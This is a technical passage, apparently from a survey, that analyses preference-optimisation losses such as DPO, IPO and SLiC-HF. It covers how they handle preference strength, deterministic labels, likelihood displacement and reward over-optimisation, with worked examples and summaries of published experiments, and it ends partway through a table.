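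The logistic loss has an error of about 16 percentage points on each pair, and the squared loss has an error of about 15. The Savage loss has its largest error, about 18 points, on the lopsided pair of Q and R, while the exponential loss has its largest, also about 18 points, on P and Q. All four losses rank Q above P, so changing the scoring rule doesn't correct the order here.

Buja and colleagues expect tailoring the weights to help most when a model is too simple to fit the true probabilities, and less when the model is flexible. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with a family of losses built on Bregman divergences. These losses all keep the same optimal policy, but the choice of divergence determines which comparisons influence training most.

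### Combining any loss with any model of choice

Zhou and colleagues extend this freedom from losses to theories of human choice. In their framework, someone chooses y over y′ with probability F(u(y) − u(y′)), where u is a utility and F is any strictly increasing function. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are special cases. The framework can't represent the P, Q and R example, because P would need a higher utility than Q and would therefore have to beat R more often than Q does, which it doesn't.

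The framework also lets people decline to choose. It requires only that F(z) + F(−z) be at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability of abstaining. Econometricians usually model abstention as a third option with its own utility, which people take when neither alternative is good enough. Zhou and colleagues instead treat it as a sign that the two options are hard to compare, even if both are good. They rule out abstention between an option and a copy of itself. If people prefer one option to another, they also require that a chain of comparisons without abstention connect the two.

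Their main theorem shows that any strictly decreasing loss f can be paired with any such F, because some strictly proper scoring rule has f, expressed through F, as its penalty for one of the two outcomes. The loss doesn't need to be convex, because properness concerns the reported probability, and F can stretch or compress the scale between probabilities and margins without changing which probability is best. The Savage loss is one non-convex example. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used an automated search to find another, which blends the logistic and exponential losses.

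The theorem, however, covers only losses that keep falling as the margin grows. This excludes the hinge loss, which goes flat, and the squared and stable preference losses, which rise beyond a margin of 1. The squared and stable preference losses can still recover η because their links are invertible.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is a third free choice. Zhou and colleagues allow any Bregman divergence that comes from a proper loss. With more than two responses, only the KL divergence comes from a loss that scores each outcome using that outcome's probability alone. With other divergences, the margin is a different function of the policy and no longer a difference between log-ratios.

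The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fitted margin equals the utility gap. Its proof starts from f as the penalty for one outcome and constructs a matching penalty for the other. Training applies f to every recorded comparison, whichever response wins, so it never uses the constructed penalty, and the best margin depends only on f and η. Suppose choices follow Thurstone's model with standard Gaussian noise and a true gap of 1. Then η is 0.841, and the logistic loss gives a margin of 1.67, which the theorem permits. The Brier score with the Gaussian link, f(v) = (1 − Φ(v))², would give a margin of 1, matching the true gap.

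Abstention raises the same problem. Zhou and colleagues show that their framework covers DPO variants that require the winner to lead by an extra margin. With an extra margin of 1, the corresponding F is σ(z − 1), so people choose each of two equally good responses 27% of the time and decline to choose 46% of the time. If the true gap is 3, they choose the better response 88% of the time and the worse one 2% of the time. Preference datasets usually leave out the abstentions, so the better response wins 98% of the recorded choices. Fitting those choices with the logistic loss would give a margin of 3.89, and fitting them with the extra-margin loss would give 4.87, although the true gap is 3.

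### The toy experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested one non-convex loss. For a chosen constant a, it equals e^(−v) for margins v above log(2/a) and bends below that point so that it never exceeds a. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with this loss for 200 steps of eight comparisons each. Another language model judged its answers against those of a model trained with the ordinary exponential loss.

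| a | Win rate against the exponential loss | η above which the best margin is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.962 |
| 6 | 54.5% | 0.900 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.692 |

The win rates are averages over two runs, and Zhou and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to support firm conclusions. The loss with a = 10 is closest of the three to the exponential loss, yet its win rate is furthest from 50%, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

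The last column follows from the formula for the loss. Once v exceeds log(a/2), the expected loss is

(1 − η)a + (η − (1 − η)a²/4)e^(−v).

If the odds η/(1 − η) are greater than a²/4, this keeps falling as v grows, so no finite margin is best, even though some judges dissent. With a = 3, all three pairs in the running example have infinite targets, so a 75% preference gets the same target as a 99% one. The loss satisfies every condition of the theorem but doesn't recover preference strength. Changing a loss to limit the influence of dissenting judgements can remove the penalty that keeps the margin finite.

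### Which link matches real judgements

These results don't show which F describes people's preferences. A single pair can't settle this, because any F that covers the full range of probabilities can match any η with a suitable margin. Comparing three responses in all three pairs provides a test, because under the right F, the margins for A over B and B over C must add up to the margin for A over C.

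In the running example, the log-odds pass this test. Under a Gaussian link, the first two probabilities correspond to gaps of 1.67 and 0.62, which together imply that A beats C 98.9% of the time instead of the true 98.2%. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 1,500 judgements of A against C, even if the first two probabilities were known exactly. A typical response in a reward-modelling dataset appears in one comparison, so developers usually choose the link by convention or by the trained model's performance, neither of which is evidence about how people judge.

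## Deterministic preferences: what each loss does when one side always wins

A response that appears in only one comparison has always won or always lost, even if people are divided about it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect many practical datasets to have only one judgement per pair, or a few at most. Even with a few judgements, an uncertain preference often looks certain. If 80% of people prefer y to y′, three judgements all agree 52% of the time, and five agree 33% of the time.

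People's preferences are almost never deterministic, and Tang and colleagues argue that losses without a bounded target are therefore reasonably well behaved in practice. Their argument does not cover the case where a model fits each label separately, which a model with billions of parameters can often do. The loss is computed from labels, so every pair then has an observed η of 1.

### When finite scores exist

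Under the logistic loss, if one response always beats another and there are no other responses, the best margin between them is infinite. With more responses, a winner's defeats in other comparisons can keep its score finite. Ford found the exact condition for finite estimates in 1957. As Butler and Whelan (2000) put it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, all the estimates exist unless the responses can be divided into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them.

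*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as a property of a graph in which an arrow runs from each winner to the response it beat. The scores are finite and unique, up to a shift, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Because this condition depends on which response won each comparison, having comparisons that link all the responses isn't enough, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes.

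Suppose the data contain one judgement for each pair: A over B, B over C, and A over C. A never loses, so the scores have no finite best values. Adding one judgement for C over A would complete a cycle and make the best scores finite, with A 0.42 above B and B 0.42 above C. Adding a judgement for B over A instead would tie A with B but leave C infinitely far below them, because C would still have no wins.

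Butler and Whelan also show how the fitted probability for two responses depends on the paths between them. If paths run both ways, the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only one way, it is 1 for the response at the start of the path. If no path connects them, it is arbitrary. When each response appears in a single comparison, no arrows join into longer paths, so the fitted probability is 1 for each recorded winner and arbitrary for every other pair.

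Reward models share parameters across responses, so they need a more general condition. Butler and Whelan take it from Albert and Anderson's 1984 work on logistic regression, in which data are completely separated if some setting of the weights scores every winner above its loser. Doubling all the scores then always lowers the loss, so no finite setting of the weights minimizes it.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when gradient descent trains a linear model on separable data with the logistic or exponential loss, the weights grow without bound, like the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin support vector machine. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to many other losses whose tails fall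 off faster than any power of the margin, and found that it fails for heavier tails.

For the three comparisons above, the widest-margin solution places A, B and C at equal intervals. The gaps between A and B and between B and C both grow like log t, and the gap between A and C grows twice as fast. The hinge loss gave the same proportions in the running example. The size of the margins mostly reflects how long training has run.

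The margin grows slowly, and each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Soudry and colleagues point out that the classifier can keep improving while its loss on held-out data rises. With larger margins, each held-out comparison that the model still gets wrong adds more to that loss.

### Three comparisons worked through

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used the same three judgements to compare DPO with IPO, starting from a reference policy that produces A, B and C equally often. Drawing a single label for each pair in the running example gives these judgements 68% of the time. It gives some other strict order 29% of the time, with the same consequences for whichever response ranks first. In the remaining 2.5%, the labels form a cycle and DPO returns the reference policy.

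DPO's loss keeps falling as long as all three gaps grow. The optimal policy always produces A, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to implement has no effect on the final policy.

Under IPO, each judgement pulls the winner's log-ratio gap over the loser towards T = 1/(2τ). By symmetry the A–B and B–C gaps are equal, so call both a. The loss is then proportional to

2(a − T)² + (2a − T)²,

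which is lowest at a = 2T/3 = 1/(3τ). The optimum is finite and moves back to the reference policy as τ grows.

The simplified hinge is zero whenever the A–B and B–C gaps are both at least 1/β. Policies with zero loss include the one that always produces A. Plain gradient descent with small steps from the reference policy would stop near the smallest such gaps, while an optimiser with momentum could go well past them. The learned policy therefore depends on where training stops.

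| Loss | Gap between neighbours | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, any β | Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, τ = 10 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Hinge, β = 1, smallest gaps | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A bounded target thus lets the developer control how far the policy moves, but it doesn't recover the preference strengths. IPO also spaces the three responses evenly, although judges prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C only 73% of the time. A weak penalty leaves the developer little control. With β = 0.1, even the hinge's smallest gaps give A more than 99.99% of the probability.

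Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the contrast by training a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. With DPO, the policy converged to always producing A at every penalty strength they tried. With IPO, it stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. Tang and colleagues found the same division when they repeated the example with more losses. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses kept raising A's probability, while the squared, hinge and squared-hinge losses limited it.

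The DPO result depends on the optimiser. The runs used Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking gradients slow it less than they slow plain gradient descent. With the same learning rate, plain gradient descent would have brought A to 98% after 18,000 steps with β = 1, but only to 63% with β = 10. A large β can therefore keep DPO further from the degenerate solution if training stops early. As Fisch and colleagues say, it limits how fast training reaches that solution but doesn't change what that solution is.

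In a second experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested a response, C, that never wins, a case they consider much more common in real data. They report that DPO removes C entirely at every penalty strength τ, while IPO lowers its probability gradually as the penalty weakens. The printed data set has only two judgements, A over B and B over A. Neither loss would change C's probability with that data, so the data set is probably missing an entry. If B also beat C once, DPO would split its output evenly between A and B, while IPO would give C 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1, consistent with the reported results.

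IPO's penalty for overshooting its target also affects the size of the gaps it learns. Fisch and colleagues compare the full data set with one that omits the judgement for A over C. IPO puts A above C by 1/τ when that judgement is omitted. Including it shrinks the gap to 2/(3τ), because the direct comparison has a target of only 1/(2τ).

### Probability on responses nobody compared

Besides producing infinite margins, training can go wrong by shifting probability from both responses in a pair to any other responses. DPO, IPO and the simplified hinge all allow this because they depend only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so the loss doesn't change when both fall by the same factor.

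This is why Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues require the comparisons to cover every response. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, nobody compares the third, and the first always beats the second. With τ = 1, IPO requires the first to be 1.65 times as likely as the second. A policy with probabilities of 41.5%, 25.2% and 33.3% satisfies this, and so does one with 1.65%, 1% and 97.35%. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.02 and 0.96, but IPO's loss doesn't include the third response's probability, so both policies minimize the loss exactly.

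Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO. They assume that each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. Training then drives the odds of every winner against its loser to infinity, for any β. A policy minimizes the loss exactly when, in the limit, it gives every loser zero probability and every winner a positive probability. The optima therefore include policies that almost never produce the winners and put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data.

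The theorem describes which solutions the loss permits, but training need not reach them. If each response had its own parameter, gradient descent would raise the winners' scores, lower the losers' scores and leave those of unseen responses unchanged. Under DPO, the unseen responses' share of the probability would then shrink toward zero. Probability can move to unseen responses only because a language model's responses share parameters, so an update for one response also changes the scores of others.

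Fisch and colleagues show this with a model that chooses each word independently. Suppose the winner is "very good answer" and the loser is "very bad answer". The shared words cancel in the margin, so training changes only two scores, raising that of "good" and lowering that of "bad". With a vocabulary of 1,000 words that start out equally likely, the winner's probability rises until "good" makes up about a third of the output. It then falls towards zero as the model puts nearly all its probability on "good good good". DPO doesn't stop before this happens, because it has no finite target for the margin. IPO does have one, but in this example it helps only if it is small enough. With β = 0.1, IPO would stop when "good" reaches 13%, before the winner's probability starts to fall, but with β = 0.05 it would stop at 96%, well after the fall has begun.

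In real language models too, the winner's probability can fall while the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used a single prompt with one-word answers, which rules out several earlier explanations, such as interference between training examples. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Some displacement is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". IPO gave similar results.

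In their explanation, the model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each word by the inner product of that vector and the word's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". If the vectors had a single coordinate, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, that difference would be +1. A step of 1 in that direction would lower the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which improves the margin, but it would also raise the score of "Yes" by 1. When the winner and loser are more alike, less of their difference points towards the winner.

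For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. The score is the inner product of the winner's summed vectors with the loser's, minus the squared length of the winner's sum. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. In each model, the winners' probabilities fell more in the groups with more similar pairs. The number of edits separating the two texts didn't predict the falls.

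The effect can be serious. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, the rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model had picked the winner. A large panel of judges might well have split almost evenly on many of these pairs, but with a single label each, they had the same training target as pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead.

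Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a condition for when the winner's probability falls. An update moves the parameters along the gradient of the winner's log-probability, with weight d_w, and against that of the loser's, with weight d_l. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is usually positive. If R is the length of the loser's gradient divided by the winner's, a small update avoids lowering the winner and raising the loser when

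ρR ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ R/ρ.

DPO and IPO always use equal weights, so the ratio of their weights is 1. If R = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the ratio would have to be between 1.2 and 3.3, so both methods lower the winner's probability. SLiC-HF can satisfy the condition when its cross-entropy target is the winner, because the cross-entropy term then adds weight only to the winner. Chen, Wu and colleagues propose rescaling the two weights during training until the condition holds. Rescaling kept the winners' probabilities up more often and improved benchmark results in several settings.

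### What the remedies do to preference strength

The oldest remedy is a separate reward model that doesn't fit its labels completely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is why two-stage RLHF is more robust than DPO in practice. The rewards that best fit unanimous labels are infinite, but early stopping and penalties on large scores keep the learned rewards finite, which in turn regularizes the policy. DPO loses this regularization because it skips the reward model.

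The preference strength that such a model learns partly reflects the amount of evidence. Suppose the total loss on a pair includes a penalty of v²/8. One label then gives a margin of 1.04, three unanimous labels give 1.76 and thirty give 3.50. The order is sensible because thirty unanimous judgements are better evidence of a high η than one. But the sizes of the margins depend on the penalty as much as on the judges' labels, and a pair with one label gets 1.04 whether its true η is 0.55 or 0.99, unless the network generalizes from similar comparisons.

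Label smoothing treats every label as if it had probability ε of being wrong. The loss on a comparison becomes (1 − ε)f(v) + εf(−v), where f is the logistic loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) traces its use in DPO to Mitchell (2023), who called the method conservative DPO. The best margin is the log-odds of η(1 − 2ε) + ε, which is at most log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, this cap is 2.20, and the three comparisons give finite gaps of 1.63 between neighbours.

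Label smoothing distorts every preference, including those whose margins would be finite without it. An 80% preference gets a margin of 1.05 instead of 1.39, and the running example's targets fall from 3, 1 and 4 to 1.83, 0.78 and 2.05, just as they would if raters flipped 10% of labels. One can still recover η for a single pair if one knows ε. The cap applies to the margin, but the policy can move much further. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 still multiplies the odds by more than three billion.

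Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the log-odds even when labels really do flip at rate ε. They propose a loss that subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

((1 − ε)f(v) − εf(−v)) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the flips, this corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, so the margin that minimizes it is the true log-odds. In tests on film reviews and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, it did better than DPO and label smoothing. But when more than a share 1 − ε of the observed labels agree, as in unanimous data, the loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

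| Share of labels that agree | DPO | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Chowdhury and colleagues, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | No minimum |
| 100% | Infinite | 2.20 | No minimum |

On a pair with one label, DPO's slope fades as the margin grows. The corrected loss's slope levels off at ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 for ε = 0.1, so training keeps pushing the margin up however large it gets. The correction therefore recovers preference strength when the model averages over many labels, but makes the distortion worse when the model memorises them. Smoothing reduces the distortion from memorised labels but does not recover strength when the model averages.

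Fisch and colleagues bring the reward model back but keep DPO's simple training. They first fit a reward model r, then train the policy to minimise the average of

(r(y) − r(y′) − v)²,

where v is DPO's margin. They call this reward distillation. The policy's target for each pair is the reward model's gap, which is always finite and can differ between pairs. If the reward model had learned the running example's gaps of 3, 1 and 4, the policy would reproduce them exactly. If it had learned gaps that are too even, the policy would copy those as well. The question of strength therefore moves to the reward model, where a developer can at least inspect and regularise the scores.

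Distillation also helps with responses nobody compared, because it needs no preference labels. A developer can score any pair of responses, including ones the policy has begun to produce during training. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises the distillation loss is the one that maximises the reward under the KL penalty. Full coverage is impossible for real text, but adding unlabelled pairs brings it closer.

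They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, varying how often the longer summary won in the training data. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, which ran against the preferences used for evaluation, distillation gave significantly better results than DPO and IPO. On unbiased dialogue data the gain was small. The best version of distillation beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. These tests measured output quality, so they don't show whether the policy's margins matched anyone's strength of preference.

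A variant without a reward model adds a penalty to DPO based on KL(π_ref, π), the KL divergence with its arguments reversed. The penalty averages over responses from the reference policy, so it becomes very large if the trained policy stops producing any of them. In a simplified analysis, Fisch and colleagues find that this variant gives each single-label pair the same finite log-ratio gap, as IPO does. It prevents the collapse but doesn't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, and it did no better than the distillation methods in their experiments.

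Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the logistic loss but change the penalty. Let z = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The KL penalty grows slowly as z increases. They add a χ² penalty, proportional to the average of (z − 1)² under the reference policy, which penalizes large increases much more. In DPO's formula, this replaces log z with z + log z.

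The best margin for a pair is still the log-odds, so the loss recovers η as before, but the new formula changes how a margin affects the policy. If β = 1, the margin is 10 and the loser's probability is unchanged, DPO makes the winner 22,000 times as likely as before, while the new formula makes it about 9 times as likely. With the running example's true gaps, the policy produces A 72.6% of the time, B 18.4% and C 9.0%, compared with 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% under the KL penalty alone. The larger gap shrinks by a larger proportion, so no change to β in DPO would give the same policy.

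This addresses a different weakness from the one IPO's bounded target addresses. On the three unanimous comparisons, no finite margin minimizes the logistic loss, and the log z term still lets the losers' probabilities go to zero. The policy would again end at (1, 0, 0) unless the developer also capped the margin. Huang and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that true rewards lie in a fixed range, so no true preference is certain.

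Under that assumption, they prove that the amount of data their method needs to do about as well as a target policy depends on how well the data cover that policy and no other. DPO lacks this guarantee. They measure coverage by averaging z over the target policy's responses, and lower values mean better coverage. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives one time in a thousand has an average of 1,000. Methods without such a guarantee may need enough data to cover every policy they could choose.

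They also prove that adding a cross-entropy term to DPO, a popular remedy for falling probabilities, doesn't give this guarantee in general. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, such a term stopped the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than removing the near-identical pairs did.

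## Training experiments: do bounded targets prevent over-optimisation?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO so that memorising labels could not increase the margins without limit. But a finite margin can still be large enough to ruin a model, and a developer can stop DPO training before its margins grow too large. Training experiments can test how much the bound helps, but their results look contradictory. In one set of runs, IPO's squared loss over-optimises like all the other losses, and in another it stays stable while DPO's logistic loss collapses.

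### Measuring over-optimisation

Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of quality that is separate from the training objective. The experiments need too many judgements to collect from people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score was still rising.

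They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants and the starting policy scores zero. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n sampling the curve was d(a − bd), which returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak.

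In these runs, a stronger KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on other training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

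The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the winner, even when the two scores were almost equal. The preferences were therefore deterministic, and the proxies' score gaps didn't match the gold model's confidence until Gao and colleagues rescaled them.

### Six losses on one task

Tang and colleagues adapted this design to direct training on comparisons, using the task of summarising Reddit posts. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled the dataset and later judged the trained policies, so the labels and the evaluation reflect the same preferences. The policies competed against a fixed opponent that had itself trained on the judge's preferences. Tang and colleagues compared the logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, squared-hinge and Savage losses at values of β from 0.01 to 100 and at two learning rates. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a test every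 2,000. (Their appendix gives the policy's size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.)

With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The curves of win rate against KL nearly coincided, with peaks of similar height at similar distances. The squared loss's bounded target therefore didn't prevent over-optimisation or produce a better policy at the peak. For each loss, runs with different β fell on a single curve. Those with a large β stayed on the near part and those with a small β reached the far part, which resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty acts like early stopping.

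The experiments could have missed small differences between the losses, because each win rate comes from 256 prompts and so has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The exponential loss did slightly better than the others, but Tang and colleagues caution that this may not be statistically significant.

The best β was about 1 for the squared and squared-hinge losses and about 10 for most of the others. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to the shape of each loss at large margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling there, so at a given β they let the policy drift further from the reference policy than losses that go flat or turn upward. They therefore need a larger β to keep the policy at the same distance.

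The best margins for a single pair suggest how large this effect should be. A margin of v corresponds to a log-ratio gap of v/β, so two losses produce the same gap when their values of β are in the same ratio as their best margins. The logistic loss therefore needs twice the β of the squared loss for nearly even pairs, 3.3 times for A over B in the running example, and 4.7 times for a 99% preference. It would need ten times the β only for a preference probability above 0.9999. The tenfold difference is thus larger than expected if the policies had averaged over dissenting judgements. It fits better with memorised labels, on which logistic margins keep growing, but the values of β may have been too widely spaced to distinguish a ratio of 3 from a ratio of 10.

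At small values of β the losses ended up at similar distances from the reference policy. The target of the squared loss is v = 1, which is a log-ratio gap of 1/β:

| β | Log-ratio gap at the target | Change in the odds of winner to loser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 10⁴³-fold |

With β = 0.01 the target is finite but so far away that it hardly restricts training.

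Tang and colleagues also trained on the original human labels and had another language model, PaLM-2, compare 2,000 summaries with those of the starting model. In this setup, every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. The best β evidently depends on the labels, the judge or the comparison summaries as well as on the loss.

### Why the penalty covers only sampled responses

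In DPO and its relatives, the only thing that holds the policy near the reference is the loss itself. Tang and colleagues show how this works by expanding the loss around the reference policy. If h is the winner's log-ratio gap over the loser, the average loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) β · average(h) + ½ f″(0) β² · average(h²).

The middle term rewards raising winners above losers, because f′(0) is negative. The last term penalises moving away from the reference policy and is smallest when h is zero for every pair.

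Both averages are over the comparisons in the dataset. The gradient of the KL penalty in two-stage RLHF, by contrast, points in the same direction as the gradient of average(h²) would if the pairs came from the current policy. The two penalties therefore push the policy in the same direction when the dataset resembles what the policy generates. If the policy starts to generate different responses, a true KL penalty accounts for them, but the penalty in the loss doesn't.

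The paper illustrates the problem with a policy that is a mixture of three bell curves and can only slide left or right. The KL divergence and the dataset penalty are both zero at the policy's starting position. But the dataset penalty also has local minima far from that position, and gradient descent could settle in one of them while the KL divergence stays high.

In Tang and colleagues' language-model runs with the squared loss, the KL divergence and the penalty rose together when β was large but did not move together when β was small. Where they rose together, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as much more drastic, but both quantities grew about a hundredfold, so the difference is in their level. A small absolute change in the penalty can still go with a large one in the KL divergence.

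Any choice of f can have only a limited effect, because a bounded target controls the log-ratio gaps between responses in the data, but the judge evaluates new responses from the trained policy.

### Three losses at three model sizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained larger models on the same summarisation task. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF losses, and seven values of β. Each run made one pass through 92,000 comparisons, in about 720 steps of 128 comparisons each. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

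With all three losses, win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the data, about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse. Training had used each comparison at most once by then, so over-optimisation doesn't require repeated passes over the data.

The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their formula for best-of-n sampling, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the hump shape than for either formula.

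DPO and SLiC-HF performed similarly, while IPO seemed less prone to over-optimisation and generally stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models did badly with every loss. They moved furthest from the reference policy and started to decline almost immediately.

The comparison at equal β favours IPO because, near the reference policy, IPO constrains the model about twice as strongly as DPO does. Some of IPO's stability may come from this difference in scale. Its largest models may also have avoided a decline because they stayed too close to the reference policy for one to occur.

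The result for SLiC-HF is harder to reconcile with the idea that a bounded target protects a model. The hinge loss has zero gradient once the preferred response leads by a margin of 1, yet it did no better than the logistic loss, whose gradient never reaches zero. One possible reason is that the hinge loss keeps its full initial gradient until the margin reaches 1. At a margin of 0.5, the logistic loss has 76% of its initial gradient and the squared loss has 50%. In a single pass with a small β, many pairs may never reach a margin of 1, and the hinge gradient would never shrink for those pairs. Rafailov and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

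They also checked whether the metrics developers monitor during training predict summary quality. For DPO and SLiC-HF, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A policy whose margins agree better with the recorded preferences therefore doesn't necessarily write better summaries.

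A falling probability for the winning responses wasn't a reliable warning sign either. The win rate improved as the average log-probability of these responses first fell below its starting value, and got worse only after the log-probability had fallen further. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some decline may be necessary for improvement. Length is another suspected cause of over-optimisation, but penalising it changed the win-rate curve without preventing the rise and subsequent fall.

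### Curvature and coverage

Agarwal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the squared loss to be more stable. They ask how close a policy gets to the best one if training brings its expected loss within ε of the minimum, and their answer depends on three conditions.

Realisability means that some available policy, π\*, attains the best margin for every pair at once. Curvature, c, measures how quickly the expected loss rises as the margins move away from those of π\*. An error of x in a log-ratio gap must cost at least (c/2)x². Coverage, C, compares errors on different responses. The average squared error in the scores, on the responses that π\* would produce, may be at most C times the average on the dataset. If no log-ratio gap exceeds R and the loss is proper, then

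average KL(π\*, π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · (Cε/c).

(Their lemmas put a factor of C in the first term as well, which makes little difference to the argument.)

The proof first shows that when the loss is nearly minimal and the curvature c is large, the margins must be nearly right, because larger errors would have raised the loss. It then uses coverage to extend this result from the dataset to the responses that π\* is likely to produce. The factor e^R appears because a policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its scores and must sum to one, so an error in one score can have an exponentially large effect on the normalising sum.

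The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. For the logistic loss, the curvature c shrinks roughly like e^(−v) as the margin v grows, so a nearly minimal loss is weak evidence that a large margin is right. Large margins also increase R, which worsens the bound further.

However, the logistic loss does better on realisability. In the running example, one policy attains all three logistic targets, but no policy attains all three squared-loss targets. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the choice model behind the squared loss is less realistic. Each loss also has its own optimal policy π\*, so a tight bound for the squared loss guarantees that the learned policy is close to that loss's optimum, which may not be the policy people would like best.

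### A collapse at 770 million parameters

To test the theory, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the summarisation task for 20,000 steps, with 32 comparisons per step. They tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss did about equally well at all three values, and they report its results at 0.5. They ran each loss both with the reference policy in the margin, as in DPO and IPO, and without it. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model.

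Both versions of the logistic loss reached their peak around step 2,000 and then collapsed. The squared loss improved about as fast at first and then largely held its level. With the squared loss, leaving out the reference policy made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. The log-probabilities of winners and losers fell under both losses, mildly under the squared loss and steeply under the logistic. (The total probability is fixed, so the rest had moved to responses outside the data.)

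At the end of training, Agarwal and colleagues measured the average log-ratio gap and the curvature of the loss at that point:

| Loss | Reference policy in the margin | Log-ratio gap | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
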